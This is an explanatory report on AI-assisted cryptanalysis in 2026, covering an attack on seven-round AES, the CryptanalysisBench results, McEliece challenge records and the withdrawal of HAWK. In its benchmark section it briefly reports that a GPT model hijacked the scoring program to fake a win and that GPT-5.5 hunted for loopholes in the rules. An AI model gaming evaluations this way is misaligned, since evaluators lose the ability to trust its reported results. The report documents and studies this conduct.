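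Sums of powers can be combined into a quantity that depends on neither s nor the order of the numbers. The gaps between 6, 4 and 3 are 1, 2 and 3. Their squares add up to 14 and their sixth powers to 794. If s is 3 instead of 2, every gap is 2.25 times as large, so the first sum grows by a factor of 2.25² and the second by 2.25⁶, and 14³/794, about 3.46, stays the same. In the AES version, the attacker calculates 13 sums with different powers and combines them into 12 ratios of one byte each. Adding the gaps without raising them to powers would not work, because each value appears in 254 gaps and an even number of copies cancels under XOR.

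Both sides must also measure their differences from the same reference message. Trying all 256 messages as the reference would undo the whole saving. But each table entry already contains eight bytes of the internal state of one message, so only an entry built around the attacker's reference message should match.

Zero has no inverse, so the formula for g fails for about two of the 255 values on average. These failures cancel in the sums only if there is an even number of them, so the table stores a second fingerprint for every entry, calculated with an extra zero. The attack misses the pair if s is zero, which happens once in 256 times, but the attacker can make up for this with about 0.4 per cent more data.

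### Making the fingerprint cheap

The 255 values have 32,385 gaps between them, so calculating 13 sums directly takes about 2^19 operations per guess. The 2013 attack needed only 1,280 table lookups per guess. The direct method would therefore take about 400 times as much work per guess, which is more than the bridge saves.

The most important optimisation avoids calculating the gaps. For three ordinary numbers, the sum of the squared gaps equals three times the sum of their squares minus the square of their sum. For 6, 4 and 3, that is 3 × 61 − 13² = 14, as before. Similar formulas work for the powers used in the attack, so the attacker can go through the 255 values once, keep running totals of their powers and combine the totals at the end. A small table lists 30 powers of every possible byte side by side, so one lookup per value updates all the totals.

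The attacker saves more computation by reusing work. They order the guesses so that most consecutive guesses differ in only one S-box input, and recalculate only what that input affects. Many guesses share parts of the partial decryption, which the attacker can calculate once and store. Both methods also speed up building the table.

Mythos Preview developed another fingerprint, which shifts and scales the values into a standard form instead of cancelling s. With ordinary numbers, one could subtract the smallest number from all of them and then divide by the largest result, so that (6, 4, 3) and (12, 7.5, 5.25) both become (1, 1/3, 0). The AES field has no natural order, so the attacker uses a few power sums to choose the shift and the scale. The fingerprint then records whether each of the 256 possible byte values occurs an odd or even number of times, and the table keeps 13 bytes of that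 record.

### From 2^99 to 2^89.3

Nasr and Carlini follow the usual convention of counting one AES encryption as 160 lookups, one for each S-box in ten rounds. The 2013 attack makes 2^96 guesses. Each guess takes 1,280 lookups, equivalent to eight encryptions, so the total time is 2^99 encryptions. The bridge reduces the number of guesses to 2^88, and the total time then depends on how long the fingerprint takes to compute. Each row from the third onwards adds one optimisation to the row above.

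| Version | Guesses | Lookups per guess | Time in encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 attack | 2^96 | 1,280 | 2^99 |
| Bridge, with gaps calculated directly | 2^88 | about 2^19 | 2^99.7 |
| Running totals of powers | 2^88 | 1,690 | 2^91.4 |
| Guesses in a convenient order | 2^88 | 973 | 2^90.6 |
| Stored partial decryptions | 2^88 | 540 | 2^89.75 |
| Standard-position fingerprint | 2^88 | 395 | 2^89.3 |

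The new attack needs 1,690 lookups per guess, which makes it 194 times as fast as the old one. A final refinement reduces the number to 388 lookups, making the new attack about 845 times as fast as the old one. Anthropic rounds these figures to 200 and 800.

The upper figure compares a heavily optimised new attack with the old one as published, although some of the optimisations would also have helped the old attack. When both attacks use them, the counted gain is about 256, as expected from removing one byte.

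### The data requirement

The data requirement is still 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that "data remains the bottleneck" and that the main attack is no better overall when judged by the largest of its data, time and memory requirements.

The attacker must also sort through 2^105 ciphertexts to find the candidate pairs, which neither the 2^99 nor the 2^89.3 figure includes. Even at only one lookup per ciphertext, sorting would require as much computation as 2^97.7 encryptions, more than 300 times as much as the new search. Adding that to both attacks would reduce the speed-up to about three and a half times. The range of 200 to 800 therefore applies only to the key search, not to the whole attack.

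In the cryptography mailing list post *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, Jon Callas doubted that the new attack was as good as the existing one, partly because of the data it needs. His criticism is too harsh, since the 2013 attack needs the same amount of data and takes longer.

### The balanced version

Attackers can reduce the data they need by building more tables, because each pair then has more chances to match. The largest requirement of Derbez and colleagues' 256-table version is its running time, 2^99. Nasr and Carlini describe a new 480-table version that needs 2^96.1 chosen plaintexts, 2^96.3 time and 2^96.1 blocks of memory. This lowers the largest requirement by a factor of about 6.5 (2.7 bits). *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* emphasizes this figure over the headline range, and it better summarizes the attack as a whole.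 The attack is still far from practical, because a victim encrypting a trillion blocks a second would need about 2.7 billion years to supply the data.

The extra tables alone do not make the attack faster. With the 2013 attack's type of entry, the 480 tables would require 2^99.2 work. The improvement comes from a third fingerprint, which uses only 16 of the 255 differences, so each entry takes much less work to calculate. To know which differences to use, the attacker must guess the key byte that determines their order. This version therefore guesses nine key bytes, as the 2013 attack does, but a different set of nine.

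The figure of 2^96.3 assumes that each byte of a wrong guess's fingerprint should match a stored one with probability 1/256, so all 12 bytes should match with probability 2^-96. Nobody can observe events that rare, but tests on real AES agreed with the assumption down to probabilities of 2^-62. An attacker who stores a longer fingerprint, based on 30 differences, doesn't need this assumption. The largest resource requirement is then 2^96.9, about 4.3 times lower than in 2013.

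Like the 2013 attack, the new one relies on standard estimates of how often pairs follow the required pattern, and it succeeds about 63 per cent of the time. Nasr and Carlini checked the work per entry with a second implementation and tested the fingerprints on 300 million suitable pairs, but they only calculated the total work for all 480 tables.

### Proof and formal verification

The attack works only if the right key guess matches the table and wrong guesses rarely do. Nasr and Carlini prove that the right guess matches except when s is zero. Their proof is mostly the short calculation behind the bridge, which anyone who knows some algebra can check.

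Wrong guesses are harder to deal with. For these, the paper includes a theorem confirmed by Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Under the theorem, if 255 field elements are chosen at random, the probability that their full standard-position fingerprint belongs to a given set of N fingerprints is at most N × 2^-200. With 2^89 fingerprints in the table and 2^88 guesses, the expected number of accidental matches would be at most 2^-23, so there would almost certainly be none.

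The theorem does not apply directly to the attack because the real table stores only 13 bytes of each fingerprint, which makes accidental matches much more common. It also assumes that a wrong key guess produces random-looking values, as earlier attacks of this type do. The theorem therefore rules out a hidden defect in the full fingerprint but does not verify the attack. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* wrongly describes the theorem as a check of the bridge identity.

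### Tests on fingerprints and small ciphers

Nasr and Carlini used experiments to study what the theorem doesn't cover. They generated three billion random collections of 255 values and counted how often the first few bytes of their fingerprints agreed. Extrapolating to all 13 bytes, they estimated that a wrong guess would match the table about once in 4,096 lookups. The attacker can eliminate these false matches with little computation by rebuilding the table entry and comparing all the values.

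The same test exposed a defect in the earlier, 12-byte fingerprint. In the version with an extra zero, the first six bytes almost determined the seventh, so the fingerprint contained only about 85 bits of information, while the attack needed about 91. The standard-position fingerprint does not have this defect. It gives a time of 2^91.3 even without the savings from reusing work between guesses, so the upper end of the published range still holds.

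In another experiment, Nasr and Carlini took one AES-128 key and tried all 2^32 values of the four last-round key bytes that the attack guesses. Only the correct value produced the right 13-byte fingerprint, and no wrong value matched it in more than five bytes. This is good evidence that wrong guesses behave randomly, although it covers only one key and one part of the guess.

The researchers could run the complete attack only on a miniature version of AES. This version also has seven rounds, but it uses a two-by-two grid of six-bit cells instead of a four-by-four grid of bytes, and its key has 24 bits. Trying every key would take about 17 million attempts, while the attack's table has about 71 billion entries, so attacking the miniature version this way is useful only as a test. The attack recovered all eight keys in one experiment and all 50 in another. It made 64 times fewer lookups than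 the 2013 attack, as expected with six-bit cells.

Nasr and Carlini also ran the attack on real seven-round AES-128 with two shortcuts. They used the secret key to choose a suitable message instead of searching 2^105 plaintexts for one, and they built only the correct table entry, which they placed among about 17 million decoys. For each key, the program tried the right guess and 16,384 wrong ones. It recovered all 50 keys, and none of its roughly 1.7 million lookups produced a false match. This shows that the steps after the search for a pair work together on the real cipher. The number of suitable pairs in the data and the behaviour of the full table remain estimates.

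### Whether the speed-up is real

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Matthew Green questioned how real the speed-up was. He argued that nobody can run 2^89 operations, so the improvement is theoretical and might disappear once someone worked out all the details. His doubt is reasonable, because counting lookups ignores much of what a processor does, and most of the optimisations replace lookups with operations that aren't counted.

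To address this kind of doubt, Nasr and Carlini measured how many processor cycles each attack needs to produce one table entry and to test one guess of the eight outer key bytes. For the 2013 attack, each test includes all 256 values of the ninth byte. They then multiplied these cycle counts by the number of entries and guesses in the full attack.

| Processor cycles | New attack | 2013 attack with the same optimisations | 2013 attack as published |
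|---|---|---|---|
| One table entry | 376 | 287 | 11,493 |
| One guess of eight key bytes | 649 | 117,141 | 371,236 |
| Full attack (projected) | 2^98.0 | 2^104.8 | 2^106.5 |

In the timing comparison, the new attack is about 360 times as fast as the published one and about 115 times as fast as the optimised one. Both gains are less than half of what the lookup counts would imply, partly because the timed program doesn't store partial decryptions, one of the new attack's optimisations. The comparison also assumes that the old attack uses a table of 2^80 entries. The version with 2^105 plaintexts needs 2^88, but correcting this changes the larger gain by only about 3 per cent.

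In complete runs on the miniature cipher, on average, the new attack took 38 seconds per key and the optimised 2013 attack took 680, so the new one was about 18 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the 64-fold reduction in lookups because each fingerprint takes longer to compute. Building the new attack's table also took longer, 27 minutes instead of 14.

These timings largely resolve Green's doubt about the key search, since the central calculations are much faster on a processor. They do not include random access to a table of about 2^90 blocks, which would be far slower than anything Nasr and Carlini timed. Including it would probably favour the new attack, which looks up at most two fingerprints for each of its 2^88 guesses, while the 2013 attack makes 2^96 lookups. The timings also leave out collecting and sorting the 2^105 ciphertexts, and including that work would make the overall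 speedup much smaller.

### A second paper on the same idea

*The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached the Cryptology ePrint Archive on 29 July, one day after Anthropic published its attack. It improves the same 2013 attack using the same part of the S-box, the inversion step. It follows the cross-ratio of four values through that step to get an equation that holds whatever key bytes AES adds before and after it.

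Bao and colleagues use this equation to match data against the table more efficiently. In their abstract, they report saving time and memory, both in building the table and in the search, but give no figures to compare with Anthropic's 2^89.3. Using less memory would improve on Anthropic's main attack, whose table is about as large as the one from 2013.

The property is also useful against fewer rounds. When four inputs to the inversion step have a particular structure, an attacker can almost always work out the differences between them from the differences between the outputs. This gives new ways to distinguish three rounds of AES from random data with fewer messages. A separate technique, which combines the algebra of the S-box with patterns in groups of 16 messages, reduces the data needed to distinguish four rounds. None of these results threatens the full cipher.

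The four authors work at universities in Beijing, Shanghai and Singapore, and their abstract does not mention Anthropic. They probably found the property independently, because a day is very little time to develop and write up three techniques, although Anthropic's announcement may have prompted them to post the paper when they did. Bao and colleagues were surprised that nobody had examined how useful such well-known properties of inversion could be in attacks of this kind. If they did work independently, specialists would have improved the 2013 attack in the summer of 2026 even without Mythos Preview.

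## Results on other ciphers and the CryptanalysisBench tests

After the attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES, Anthropic used Mythos Preview on other ciphers and found more attacks, but it has published few details of them. In July 2026, a group from Anthropic and several universities released test results for five language models on 191 cryptographic tasks. Saarinen, working independently of Anthropic, used AI tools to break five challenge keys for a different kind of encryption.

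### Attacks on LEA, Serpent and three other algorithms

The largest further gain is on the Lightweight Encryption Algorithm (LEA), a block cipher for low-power devices. *Advanced Vector Extensions 512 Acceleration of LSH and LEA-GCM* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes LEA as a Korean standard, and it is also part of an international one. According to Anthropic, the best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needs 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 steps of work, far more than anyone could carry out. Mythos Preview found an attack on 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, or at most about 17 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer.

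Anthropic can run this attack from end to end on a random key and check whether it finds the key, so the company is much more confident in it than in the AES attack, which nobody can run. But it was still studying exactly how much data the attack needs and how well it extends to 14 rounds. Some keys are harder to recover than others, which may be why the announcement gives the running time as under an hour in one place and a few hours in another. The attack does not affect the full 24-round cipher.

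Serpent, a finalist in the competition that produced AES, has 32 rounds. Anthropic reports a practical key-recovery attack on six of them, whereas published attacks need more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. Anthropic gives no figures for the new attack and doesn't say outright that anyone has run it, although "practical" implies that someone could.

Mythos Preview also improved attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and on two hash functions, Poseidon and SHA-1, but by less than a factor of ten (about 3.3 bits). Anthropic doesn't specify which attacks the model improved, or whether the saving is in time, data or memory. These figures are probably estimates. The SHA-1 result matters least, because researchers had already produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. Poseidon is newer, and the Ethereum Foundation has a research programme devoted to attacking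 it. *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026) reviews that programme.

Anthropic said in July that it hoped to release the details soon, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. No outside group appears to have confirmed or corrected the figures, and outside cryptographers still have only a few sentences by which to judge the LEA result. If the LEA figures are right, that result is a much bigger improvement than the AES one, because an attack that was impossible now takes an hour.

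### How CryptanalysisBench works

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports failures as well as successes, whereas Anthropic's list of successes doesn't show how often the model fails. Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic, including Nasr and Carlini. The other five are academics, including Orr Dunkelman, who co-wrote the 2010 attack on seven-round AES.

The benchmark covers six families of cryptographic schemes: hash functions, block ciphers, authenticated encryption (which also detects tampering), public-key encryption, key-encapsulation mechanisms (which let two parties agree on a secret key) and digital signatures. Of the 191 tasks, 183 come from four NIST competitions, and nearly all of those involve schemes NIST did not choose.

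The first tier contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second contains 142 schemes for which Fluri and colleagues found no published attack fast enough to run within the test's limits. Many of these may have no practical attack, so each also comes in easy, medium and hard weakened versions. For AES, these have four, five and six rounds. For schemes without an established way of weakening them, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed smaller parameters, aiming for attacks that would take between 2^30 and 2^80 operations. A further challenge set contains well-known ciphers with just enough rounds to make the best known attack impractical, including seven-round AES.

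The benchmark scores each break through a game. The model receives the scheme's source code and works in a sandbox, while a separate program holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The model has two hours to write an attack script, and the script has another two hours to win against fresh keys. It is easy to check whether a script has recovered a key, forged a message or found two inputs with the same hash. If the script only has to tell which of two messages the program encrypted, it must be right in at least 17 of 20 games, which random guessing achieves about once in 800 attempts. Each model tries every task twice and passes if either attempt succeeds.

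The benchmark therefore counts only breaks that have run from end to end, which excludes attacks that exist only on paper, such as Mythos Preview's on seven-round AES. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) wrongly implies that the HAWK and AES attacks came from these tests, whose 191 tasks don't include HAWK.

In an early version of the benchmark, a GPT model took control of the game program and produced a false report of a win, which the checker accepted. In the final version, GPT-5.5 still spent much of its time on the hardest tasks looking for loopholes in the rules instead of attacking the cryptography.

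### What the five models broke

| Model | First tier (of 49) | Second tier, full strength | Second tier, at least one version (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |

The five models' first-tier scores range from 65 to 86 per cent. GLM-5.2, the weakest, is the only one with publicly downloadable weights. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work, but they had access to Mythos 5 through their colleagues at Anthropic. The scores therefore cover only some of the models that existed in July 2026.

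This ability is recent. Among older Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, broke nine of the first-tier schemes, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 broke none.

About 78 per cent of each model's first-tier breaks exploit the design of the scheme. The rest exploit bugs in the designers' code that Fluri and colleagues deliberately left unrepaired. When a model failed, it had usually found the right weakness but ran out of time before it had a working program. In a separate test, Mythos 5 had sixteen hours per task instead of two, and its first-tier score rose from 42 to 47. In one of the additional breaks, it took almost nine hours to break SIKE, the NIST candidate that was broken in 2022.

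The second tier was much harder. Most successes there were on the easy versions, where the models used textbook methods that would not work against the full-strength schemes. On the hard versions, Mythos 5 broke about eight schemes by real cryptanalysis, and the other models broke about one each. Each model also had eight or nine wins that came only from mistakes in how a scheme had been weakened.

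### Remembered attacks

Since every first-tier scheme has a published attack, a model might succeed by remembering it. Fluri and colleagues told the models to work from first principles, forbade them to look up the schemes online and read the transcripts for signs of recall. On FEAL-4, a 1987 cipher used as a textbook example, the Claude models recognised the standard attack almost at once. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 didn't mention it, instead turning the cipher into equations for a general-purpose solver.

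Transcripts can't establish whether a model remembered an attack or worked it out, because a model told not to rely on memory may present a remembered attack as its own reasoning. On two schemes, Mythos 5 wrote that it "shouldn't recall the known attack but should analyze the code".

AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, was a cleaner test because the efficient attack on its central component appeared in May 2026, and the training data of every model with a disclosed cutoff ended by January. The attack works when an owner has used the same secret with several different public starting values, and an attack that needs fewer values is stronger. The published paper's main method works with 11. No model reproduced that method, and none succeeded with 15 values or fewer. But Mythos 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 recovered the secret from 25 values with a simpler method, using a trick that isn't in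 the paper. The paper's simple method needs about 109. This is good evidence that the models can devise attacks they have not read about, although it is only one scheme and their attack was weaker than the best human one.

Fluri and colleagues also gave three of the models a description of the known attack on each first-tier scheme. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 to 45, mainly because the description directed it to an easier target, such as forging one message instead of recovering the whole key. Mythos 5 improved only from 42 to 44, so memory of the known attacks probably explains little of its score.

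### The flaws in SpoC and KINDI

In the second tier, the five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength. They broke ten of these by exploiting bugs in the designers' code. Two more, LIMA and DAGS, had specifications that left out a necessary precaution, so a programmer could follow them exactly and still write an insecure program. Only the remaining two, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in the design itself. Mythos 5 found both design flaws, Sonnet 5 found the one in SpoC, and the other three models found neither. The headline range of 6 to 12 full-strength breaks per model therefore overstates the models' skill at cryptanalysis.

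SpoC is an authenticated-encryption scheme for small devices. It loads the secret key and a nonce, a number meant to be used only once, into an internal state, then scrambles the state with a permutation. The permutation is public and anyone can run it backwards, so the key is safe only as long as nobody sees the whole state. One version, SpoC-128, normally scrambles the state once before it processes any data, but skips this step if there is no data.

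An attacker can exploit this by requesting two encryptions, one of an empty message and one of a single block, and choosing the nonce for each. Together, the two answers reveal the whole state after one permutation. The attacker then runs the permutation backwards and reads the 128-bit key from the starting state.

Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, using the same two requests. Earlier published attacks either targeted weakened forms of SpoC or needed a great deal of data to attack its smaller variant. Fluri and colleagues know of no previous report of the flaw. The attack is the most convincing new result in the benchmark because it completely breaks an unmodified scheme and is simple enough for anyone to check. It is also a much shallower discovery than the HAWK attack, and NIST had already passed over SpoC.

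KINDI is a key-encapsulation mechanism that competed in NIST's main post-quantum process. In schemes of this type, an attacker can often learn the secret key by sending slightly altered ciphertexts and watching how the recipient reacts. In a much simplified example, the recipient computes 3,063 and rounds it to the nearest thousand to get the message, 3. The extra 63 depends on the secret key. The attacker adds to the ciphertext and finds that the message is still 3 after adding 436 but becomes 4 after adding 437. Since rounding changes at 3,500, the extra must be 63. With enough such measurements, the attacker can work out the key.

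The usual defence is for the recipient to encrypt the decrypted message again and reject the ciphertext if the result differs from what arrived. KINDI's designers left this step out to save time. They justified this with a lemma in their security proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given shared key. The lemma is false, because a slightly altered ciphertext can still produce the same key. Mythos 5 used this to build a working attack that recovers the secret key. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported the error before.

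### Saarinen's McEliece records

Some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. It includes Luo's attack on HAWK with GPT-5.6 and the records that Saarinen presented in August 2026 for the McEliece cryptosystem, a public-key encryption scheme from 1978. A McEliece public key is an error-correcting code with its structure disguised, and anyone who uncovers the structure can decrypt the messages.

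The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates ran a contest in 2023 and 2024 to break small McEliece keys. It labelled each challenge by the number of bits of work that a crude brute-force search would take. The hardest one that anybody had broken by the deadline was TII-83. Saarinen recovered the keys for five harder ones:

| Challenge | Time | Memory | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
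| TII-252 | 6 min 15 s | 2.7 GiB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-246 | 3 min 11 s | 2.7 GiB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-240 | 3 min 6 s | 2.7 GiB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-213 | 6 h 45 min | 144 GiB | 28-processor server |
| TII-129 | 4 h 30 min | 80 GiB | 28-processor server |

All five attacks ran from end to end. Saarinen checked the keys with the contest's official scripts and published them, so outsiders can verify these results more easily than Anthropic's claims about LEA and Serpent. But the labels exaggerate the achievement, because they measure the work a brute-force search would take and Saarinen's method doesn't search that way. For example, a laptop broke TII-252 in minutes, while TII-129 took hours on a server.

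His method, HOVER, extends a key-recovery attack that Tobias Hemmert published earlier in 2026. Hemmert's attack computes a set of matrices from the public key, in which a few hidden directions lead to the secret. HOVER finds those directions by linear algebra instead of searching. It works only when the polynomial that defines the secret code has a low degree, which was between 9 and 11 in the five challenges. Classic McEliece, the version that the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2026, uses degrees of 64 and above, so these records don't threaten it.

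Saarinen credits his experiments with AI for the discovery of HOVER. He describes AI-assisted cryptanalysis as an interactive process in which the researcher asks for code and tests step by step, and he has models from different companies check one another's work. He is also a professional cryptographer, whereas the people who ran Mythos Preview on HAWK and AES were not specialists. His records are therefore good evidence that AI tools make an expert more productive, but weaker evidence of what a model can discover by itself.

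## Disclosure, outside checks and the withdrawal of HAWK

Anthropic sent Mythos Preview's attack to HAWK's designers in June, at least four weeks before the public learned of it on 28 July. It timed the announcement on NIST's mailing list to coincide with the release of its papers. It also gave advance copies to partners in the US government and industry. The company doesn't name the agencies, so it is unclear whether NIST, which was running the competition, knew about the attack beforehand.

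| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | NIST advances HAWK to the third round |
| June | Anthropic sends its attack to HAWK's designers |
| 25 June | Nelson and colleagues publish their supposed polynomial-time attack |
| 5 July | Saarinen publishes his rebuttal of it |
| 17 July | Date on the preprint of Luo's GPT-5.6 attack |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes its papers and posts to NIST's mailing list; Daniel Apon replies that the result checks out |
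| 29 July | HAWK's designers withdraw the scheme, and NIST then updates its candidate page |

Security researchers usually delay publication so that a vendor can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. HAWK had no users to protect, so the main benefit of waiting was that its designers could check the mathematics. Nelson and colleagues had published without a working implementation and had to admit a mistake within five days.

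The delay also wasted some researchers' effort. When Saarinen published his rebuttal on 5 July, HAWK's designers already had a working attack, but his readers could reasonably have concluded that HAWK was still secure. Other cryptographers kept working on attacks weaker than the one the designers had already seen. Their work did produce attacks by people who had probably not seen Anthropic's.

### The forum thread

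Stephen Weis, co-author of Anthropic's HAWK paper, announced the result on pqc-forum, the public mailing list for NIST's post-quantum competitions. The fullest published account of the thread comes from Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells inventories of the cryptography its customers use. By that account, Weis credited the attack to Mythos Preview "with minimal technical guidance from people", gave the new estimates of the work needed to attack HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, and said that the attack did not affect Falcon, ML-DSA or other lattice schemes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that he also thanked HAWK's team for helping to verify the result.

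The cryptographer Daniel Apon replied the same day, saying that he had independently checked the result and that it held up. Accounts differ on how long he took. Qtonic Quantum says he replied about five hours after Weis's post, *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* says only "within hours", and a figure of one hour has also circulated. The five-hour figure is the best supported, because Qtonic Quantum cites the thread directly and also places the reply that evening, but none of these accounts gives the times of the messages.

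HAWK's team posted its withdrawal the next morning, about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had already had between four and eight weeks to study the attack and decide what to do if it held up. They were also checking Luo's attack, which he had disclosed in the same thread. Meanwhile, other participants had started to discuss how the field should check AI-generated claims.

### Who checked the HAWK attack

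The most substantial outside check came from HAWK's designers. Straznickas and Weis acknowledge that HAWK's designers, including Thomas Pornin, reviewed the paper and helped in particular to credit earlier authors. The team was unusually well qualified to do both, since two of its members, Ducas and Pulles, had worked out methods that the attack uses. The designers also had a strong reason to look for mistakes, because the attack threatened their own scheme.

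In their withdrawal notice, the designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover an equivalent secret key. This confirms the mathematics and its effect on HAWK's security, but it doesn't show that they ran Anthropic's program or recovered a key with it. The Hacker News noted that it was unclear from Weis's post whether the team had reviewed the proof, run the program or both, and the acknowledgement in the paper doesn't settle the question.

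Even less is public about Apon's check, and neither account of his reply specifies whether he read the proof, ran the code or recovered a key. He could have tested the central claims without a large computer, because Anthropic released a script that confirms the shape of the new lattice and the number of its shortest vectors on small random keys. A full recovery of a HAWK-256 key takes an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, so it would just fit into five hours but not into one. He most likely checked the argument, perhaps with small experiments. He knew the subject well, having helped find the error in Nelson and colleagues' attack a month earlier.

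No outsider appears to have published a fresh key recovery. The Hacker News found none on 29 July, and *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) had found none by 8 August. The released program makes such a test possible because it can generate new keys to attack, though it accepts only HAWK-256 keys. It produces a 592-byte decoded key, which can sign messages just as well as the owner's key, but it doesn't recover the 96-byte seed from which the owner generated that key.

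Straznickas and Weis generated the two key pairs they attacked, so they already had the secret keys, and a sceptic would learn little from seeing those keys. It would be more convincing if someone else generated a key pair, published only the public key and received a valid signature in return. Saarinen's McEliece records have this advantage because the contest's organisers made the keys.

The lack of a reproduction is still a small gap in the evidence. The proof and the program are public, and HAWK's designers, who were best placed to find an error, withdrew the scheme after working on it for about four years. They would very probably have found any serious flaw in the attack.

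### Who checked the AES attack

The AES result has much less outside support than the HAWK result. Anthropic says it consulted academics to confirm its findings, but it doesn't name them or say which of the two attacks they examined. Its announcement describes only its own two researchers checking the AES attack, which they spent nearly a month on. No outside cryptographer appears to have publicly confirmed the whole attack.

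Orr Dunkelman, who co-authored the 2010 attack and was working with Nasr and Carlini on CryptanalysisBench, was an obvious candidate to review the AES paper. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention whether he read it.

According to The Hacker News, Anthropic released code for every experiment in the paper, with separate implementations in C, Python and Rust for testing parts of the attack. Anyone who runs that code can confirm that the attack finds keys in the miniature cipher and that the fingerprints behave as described on real AES. The total work for the full attack would still be calculated rather than measured.

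Bao and colleagues, whose paper was posted a day after Anthropic's, improved the same 2013 attack using the same property of the S-box. This makes it very likely that the central idea is sound. But they did not examine Anthropic's fingerprints or its figure of 2^89.3, so their paper supports the idea more than the claimed speed-up.

People were also under less pressure to check the AES result. HAWK's designers had to decide whether to keep their scheme in a competition, but the AES attack covers only seven rounds and nobody can run it, so it didn't require anyone to change anything.

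### Why a scheme that nobody could break was withdrawn

HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 remained impractical to attack, but neither still met the security level its designers had proposed it for. NIST's lowest security category requires a scheme to be at least as hard to break as finding an AES-128 key by brute force, which NIST estimates would take about 2^143 gates. The highest category sets the same requirement for AES-256, at about 2^272 gates. The designers had estimated that breaking HAWK-512 would take 2^150 gates, which met the lowest category, and that breaking HAWK-1024 would take 2^288, which met the highest.

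After the attack, the proof-based estimate for breaking HAWK-512 is 2^108 gates, which is too low for any security category. The same estimate for HAWK-1024 drops to 2^182, well short of the highest category but above the lowest. The heuristic estimate for HAWK-1024 is 2^147, only narrowly above the lowest category's threshold. These comparisons leave out the memory the attack needs. Including it would help HAWK somewhat, but it would have to add a factor of 2^35 to bring even the proof-based estimate for HAWK-512 up to the lowest category.

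The simplest repair was to double the parameters, replacing HAWK-512 with HAWK-1024. A public key and signature together would then take 3,661 bytes, compared with 3,732 for ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA. HAWK's size advantage over ML-DSA-44 would fall from 58 per cent to 2 per cent, and its combined key and signature would be 2.3 times as large as Falcon-512's.

The signature would still be half as long as ML-DSA-44's, which would help where the recipient already has the public key. But the public key would be almost twice as long as ML-DSA-44's, and a secure website usually has to send public keys along with signatures. At the highest security level, the designers would have needed a new version with n = 2,048. If its keys and signatures were at least twice as long as HAWK-1024's, a public key and signature together would take more than 7,300 bytes, slightly above the 7,219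 bytes for ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA.

The designers also considered a higher rank, which means building the secret key from a matrix larger than two by two. They probably saw this as a repair because it would make the attack's equations nonlinear. The equations are linear only because a two-by-two matrix with determinant 1 has a simple inverse, whereas inverting a three-by-three matrix involves multiplying entries together.

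A higher rank also makes keys and signatures larger. HAWK's public key is a two-by-two table of polynomials, and the owner has to publish two of the four. In a three-by-three table, three of the nine entries can be computed from others and the determinant fixes one more, which leaves five to publish. With polynomials of the same length, the public key would be roughly two and a half times as large before compression. Signatures would grow because they would describe vectors with three parts instead of two.

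The team said it withdrew HAWK because of these drawbacks. According to The Hacker News, the team concluded that the straightforward repairs, including doubled parameters and higher-rank modules, would make HAWK uncompetitive. That judgement is hard to dispute, because NIST had wanted another lattice scheme only if it performed much better than both ML-DSA and Falcon. With doubled parameters, HAWK would probably still have signed faster than Falcon, since HAWK-512 was four times as fast and signing takes a little over twice as long when the polynomials are doubled in length. It would also have avoided floating-point arithmetic, but ML-DSA already does that.

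Before the attack, HAWK-1024 was about as large as ML-DSA-44 but offered far more security: it was a candidate for the highest security category, while ML-DSA-44 is for the second lowest. HAWK-1024's size was therefore a strength, and became a problem only when the attack brought its security down to roughly the level that HAWK-512 had claimed. Qtonic Quantum misreads the comparison when it cites a thread participant's remark about the similar sizes as evidence that HAWK was already marginal before the attack.

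### The designers' account

Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* gives the view of Ducas, a professor there who also works at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science. In his view, the attack showed that this design was less secure than the team had hoped, but it did not completely break HAWK or undermine the mathematics behind it. He thinks HAWK could still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete.

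The designers pushed for efficiency knowing that it was risky. "We went one step too far in comparison with the now standardised methods," Ducas said. He didn't specify the step, but HAWK's compactness came from a highly structured lattice, and the attack exploits that structure. The designers still achieved one of their aims, which was to get other cryptographers to take a new kind of lattice problem seriously and test it.

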